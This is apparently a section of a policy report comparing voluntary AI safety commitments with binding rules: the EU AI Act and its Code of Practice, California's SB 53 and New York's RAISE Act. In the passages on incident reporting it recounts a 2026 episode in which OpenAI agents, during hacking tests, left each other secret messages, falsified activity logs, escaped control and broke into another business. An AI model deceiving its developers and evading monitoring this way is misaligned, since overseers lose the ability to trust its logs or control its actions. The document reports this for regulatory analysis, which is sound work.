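In both Gujarat and the nuclear industry, a government body received inspectors' findings and could shut down a plant. The Deepwater Horizon commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but can't replace it. One of its warnings was a voluntary programme, begun in 2004, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks. The agency's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged their exposure to falling house prices.

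A distant threat of regulation may also be too weak. European carmakers knew in 1998 that missing their target might lead to a law, but it would be ten years before anyone knew whether they had missed it, and the law would apply to every company regardless of its efforts. AI developers face a similarly vague threat from Congress.

A nuclear utility in the 1980s knew that bad safety practices could lead the NRC to close its plant. CAISI can't block the launch of an AI model, and an AI developer in 2026 can't tell which safety failures, if any, the White House would punish by other means.

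## Do binding rules do better?

The European Union has the power that CAISI lacks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand a developer's documents, test its models, fine it and take a dangerous model off the European market. California has had a narrower law on frontier models since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. All three laws make developers answerable for their safety work, but mostly let them decide how much risk is acceptable. It is too early to tell whether any of these laws has made models safer.

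### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Every company that puts such a model on the European market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must also evaluate them, including by red teaming, reduce serious risks, guard the models against theft and report serious incidents.

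The Act doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. Harmonised standards could eventually specify both, but for now the Commission relies on a Code of Practice that came out in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies and others. Signing is voluntary, but developers have to show that they comply with the Act, which they can do by following the Code or in some other way.

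The Code's chapter on safety and security builds on the Seoul commitments. As under those commitments, each signatory writes its own safety framework, sets its own risk tiers and decides which tiers it will accept. Unlike the commitments, the Code requires it to give the framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The signatory must also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and must normally let outside evaluators test the model.

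Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. A company that refused to sign at Seoul had no duties, but Meta must still obey the Act and has only given up the easier way of showing that it does.

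### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company earning $65 billion a year, as Anthropic was on track to do by July, 3% would be almost $2 billion.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety, security and copyright. A company that answers with half-truths risks a fine, according to *Bruselas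 manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was high time for developers "to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The AI Office has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which draws on a Euronews report. This is probably the clearest example so far of what a binding rule adds. The outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research could study the Hugging Face attack only on OpenAI's terms. They looked at 18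 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed warning signs in May, and agreed not to examine how well the company had responded, Mission Local reported. The AI Office can ask about the earlier warning signs and the company's response without OpenAI's permission, although the public may never see the answers.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One difficulty is that the Act excludes testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. If the companies win that argument, Europe's rules will have a large gap in the period when developers run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

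The Commission was also slow to learn of the Hugging Face break-in. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company's blog post, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The AI Office has since opened channels for whistleblowers, the public and companies that build on other developers' models.

### California's law

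California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to:

- publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, such as risk thresholds, the security of model weights and the company's own use of its models, and comply with it;
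- publish a report when it releases a new model, with a summary of its risk assessments and of any part outsiders played in them;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally;
- report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation. Only the state attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

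Some of these duties would have settled arguments about earlier promises. SB 53 makes no exception for "experimental" releases like Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it counts a model as deployed once the developer makes it available for others to use. OpenAI also could not decide for itself whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model, because under SB 53 that depends on the amount of computing used to train it.

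### How a company's own promise becomes enforceable

California's legislators noted that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some did not report enough. Their bill made publication compulsory. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

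Suppose a developer is about to release the model from the earlier example, which can take over a hospital's network without human help.

1. The developer's published framework includes a rule that it will not release such a model until outside experts have spent 40 hours trying, and failing, to get past its safeguards.
2. The experts get past them in ten hours.
3. The developer launches the model anyway. Before 2026 it would have broken a promise, and critics could have complained. Now it has broken the law, and the attorney general can sue.
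4. If the developer also announces that the model passed, it may have committed a second violation by making a false statement about its compliance.

Now suppose the framework requires only "appropriate" safeguards. The developer could argue that ten hours is appropriate, and the attorney general would struggle to prove otherwise. The developer could also start with the 40-hour rule and cut it to eight hours just before the launch. It would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, so the public might learn of the new rule only after the model was on sale.

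A law can penalize developers for breaking their own safety commitments while letting them decide what to commit to. This is useful when developers don't do what they promised, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that makes a specific commitment takes on a legal risk that a vaguer competitor avoids, so the law can discourage the commitments that make safety frameworks worth reading. A minimum standard for what every framework must contain would largely remove that problem.

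The attorney general also has to find out about a violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that nobody routinely inspects developers, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

Even if the fine were certain to be imposed, it would be small. A company that earns $65 billion a year takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The earlier rough estimate put the cost of a six-week delay at $750 million, so a company that cared only about money would launch and pay the fine. Embarrassment, lawsuits from other people and the loss of cautious customers probably deter companies more than the fine does.

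### The break-in that didn't count

The Hugging Face attack was the first serious test of California's incident reporting. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage). The attack caused none of these.

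The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI case comes closer to fitting this category, because the agents left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. The law excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but that exclusion may not apply because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. A court might therefore disagree with the official, though it would also have to find that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

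If the official was right, agents can escape a company's control, hide what they did and break into another business without anyone having to tell the state. The European Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches would suit this kind of incident better, because it doesn't depend on anyone being hurt. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the attack, and OpenAI has called for a stronger SB 53.

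State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill would also have required annual outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, after eight of California's members of Congress called the risks hypothetical.

### New York's law

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed in March 2026, instead has the same requirements for frameworks and model reports as California's law, according to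 Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. But its definition also depends largely on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so the state may mostly get faster reports of very rare events. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the reports are exempt from public records law, as in California.

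The more important difference may be that New York has a dedicated office that can write further rules. If the law's definitions prove too narrow, the office may be able to ask for more without waiting for legislators. Large developers must register with it by 1 January 2027. On 17 November, the state attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

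| | EU AI Act, with the Code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable? | The developer, but the Commission can challenge it | The developer | The developer |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports? | The AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
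| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Can officials take a model off the market? | Yes | The law gives them no such power | The law gives them no such power |

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that Illinois has a similar law that starts in 2027. A paper from the GW Regulatory Studies Center suggests that the three states could set a national standard in practice, because developers will probably follow the strictest common rules everywhere.

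### Has anyone behaved differently?

There is little evidence either way. At the August hearing, seven months after SB 53 took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with" the law.

The largest developers may not have needed to change much, because they had published frameworks before SB 53 applied. Any effect of the law should be easier to see among companies that published late or not at all.

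One possible sign of more cautious wording is that Anthropic removed its general duty to pause in February 2026, less than two months after California's SB 53 made frameworks enforceable. A lawyer might well advise a company to drop a sweeping promise once breaking it becomes illegal. But Anthropic gave other reasons, and nothing public shows that SB 53 played a part. A company worried only about lawsuits would probably have avoided adding the extra reporting in the new version.

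Researchers could easily test one effect of California's law by counting the days between each model's release and its safety report, before and after January 2026. If the law works as written, late reports should have become rare in California, while reporting times should have changed less at companies below the law's thresholds.

California must also publish an anonymised summary of incident reports every year from 2027. A summary with no incidents wouldn't mean models had behaved well, since the state didn't count the Hugging Face attack. New York's law hasn't taken effect. In Europe, the Commission has had its powers for only four months, and a request for information doesn't by itself make a model safer.

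### Why Congress has not passed a law

On 24 September 2026, the Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. It would also require developers to give the government access to a model 45 days before release and to report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours in some cases. Mills reports that a violation would cost up to $250,000 a day. A six-week violation would therefore cost up to $10.5 million, which is much more than California's maximum but small compared with the revenue from a new model.

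Warner tried to get the bill through the Senate on 29 September, the day the six companies signed the White House accord. A Republican objection blocked it, and Warner vowed to keep pushing (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill had been public for five days, and bills that new rarely pass anyway.

A broader bipartisan effort stalled the same week. Senators had been negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). They disagreed about how far the bill should go, and by the end of September it was unclear whether they could introduce it before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). President Trump's opposition to regulation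 made agreement harder (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*).

The FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan bill that critics preferred to Anthropic's draft, has not become law either. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

The administration has put more effort into limiting state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump used an executive order to tell the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needs Congress or the courts to block these laws.

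The White House's *National Policy Framework* (March 2026) asks Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. It argues that development crosses state borders and affects foreign policy and national security, which is a reasonable argument for one national law. But it also asks Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI, and to rely on existing regulators and "industry-led standards" instead. If Congress did only this, it would remove the state duties on frontier developers without replacing them. OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's draft bill would at least replace them with some federal duties.

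State law could also weaken the White House commitments that AI companies made in 2023. The companies intended them to last until regulations covered "substantially the same issues". A company could now argue that California's law has ended its commitments, even on subjects the law barely touches, such as bug bounties.

### The objections to binding rules

Critics of regulation point out that laws take years while models change in months, and Europe's experience supports them. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, gained full powers over general-purpose models in 2026 and has postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems until December 2027. California was faster. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a year after legislators introduced it. Opponents of regulation also cause some of the delay. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have put state policy about two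 years ahead had it become law.

Rules can also turn into paperwork, as certification did for the chemical industry. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 because the law requires disclosure and incident reports rather than rigid technical requirements or approval before release, which leaves room to experiment. That approach is sensible for now because the tests are so immature. But a company can disclose a poor process, and disclosure is most likely to become paperwork when nobody checks it against what the company does. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence for later laws and say California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. An earlier draft of the bill would have done more by requiring annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California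 State Assembly.

Governments are also short of people who understand frontier models. Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire at New York's AI office in September 2026, less than four months before the state's law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The pool of experts is so small that, after working on *Trust but Verify*, one author joined Anthropic, another joined California's Office of Emergency Services and an adviser joined OpenAI. However, UK AISI has shown that a government can build a team that can find flaws developers missed. A regulator without such a team will depend on the companies to explain their results, so the shortage is a reason to hire before writing demanding rules.

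Companies can shape laws, not only voluntary standards. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. New York made a similar cut. These changes show that capture is a real problem, but outsiders can at least see them because legislators publish each version of a bill. A company writes all of its own voluntary framework, often without showing anyone the drafts.

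The objection about foreign rivals is harder to answer. If strict rules slow American developers, Chinese ones may catch up, and people anywhere can download their open-weight models. Wiener concedes that "the genie is out of the bottle" with such models. Disclosure rules like California's are unlikely to slow anyone much, but a power to block releases could. European law applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, so it can keep a careless developer's product out of a large market. It can't delete weights people have already downloaded, and it doesn't cover models that a company builds and uses only in China. Voluntary promises have done no better in China, judging by Zhipu's missing Seoul framework.
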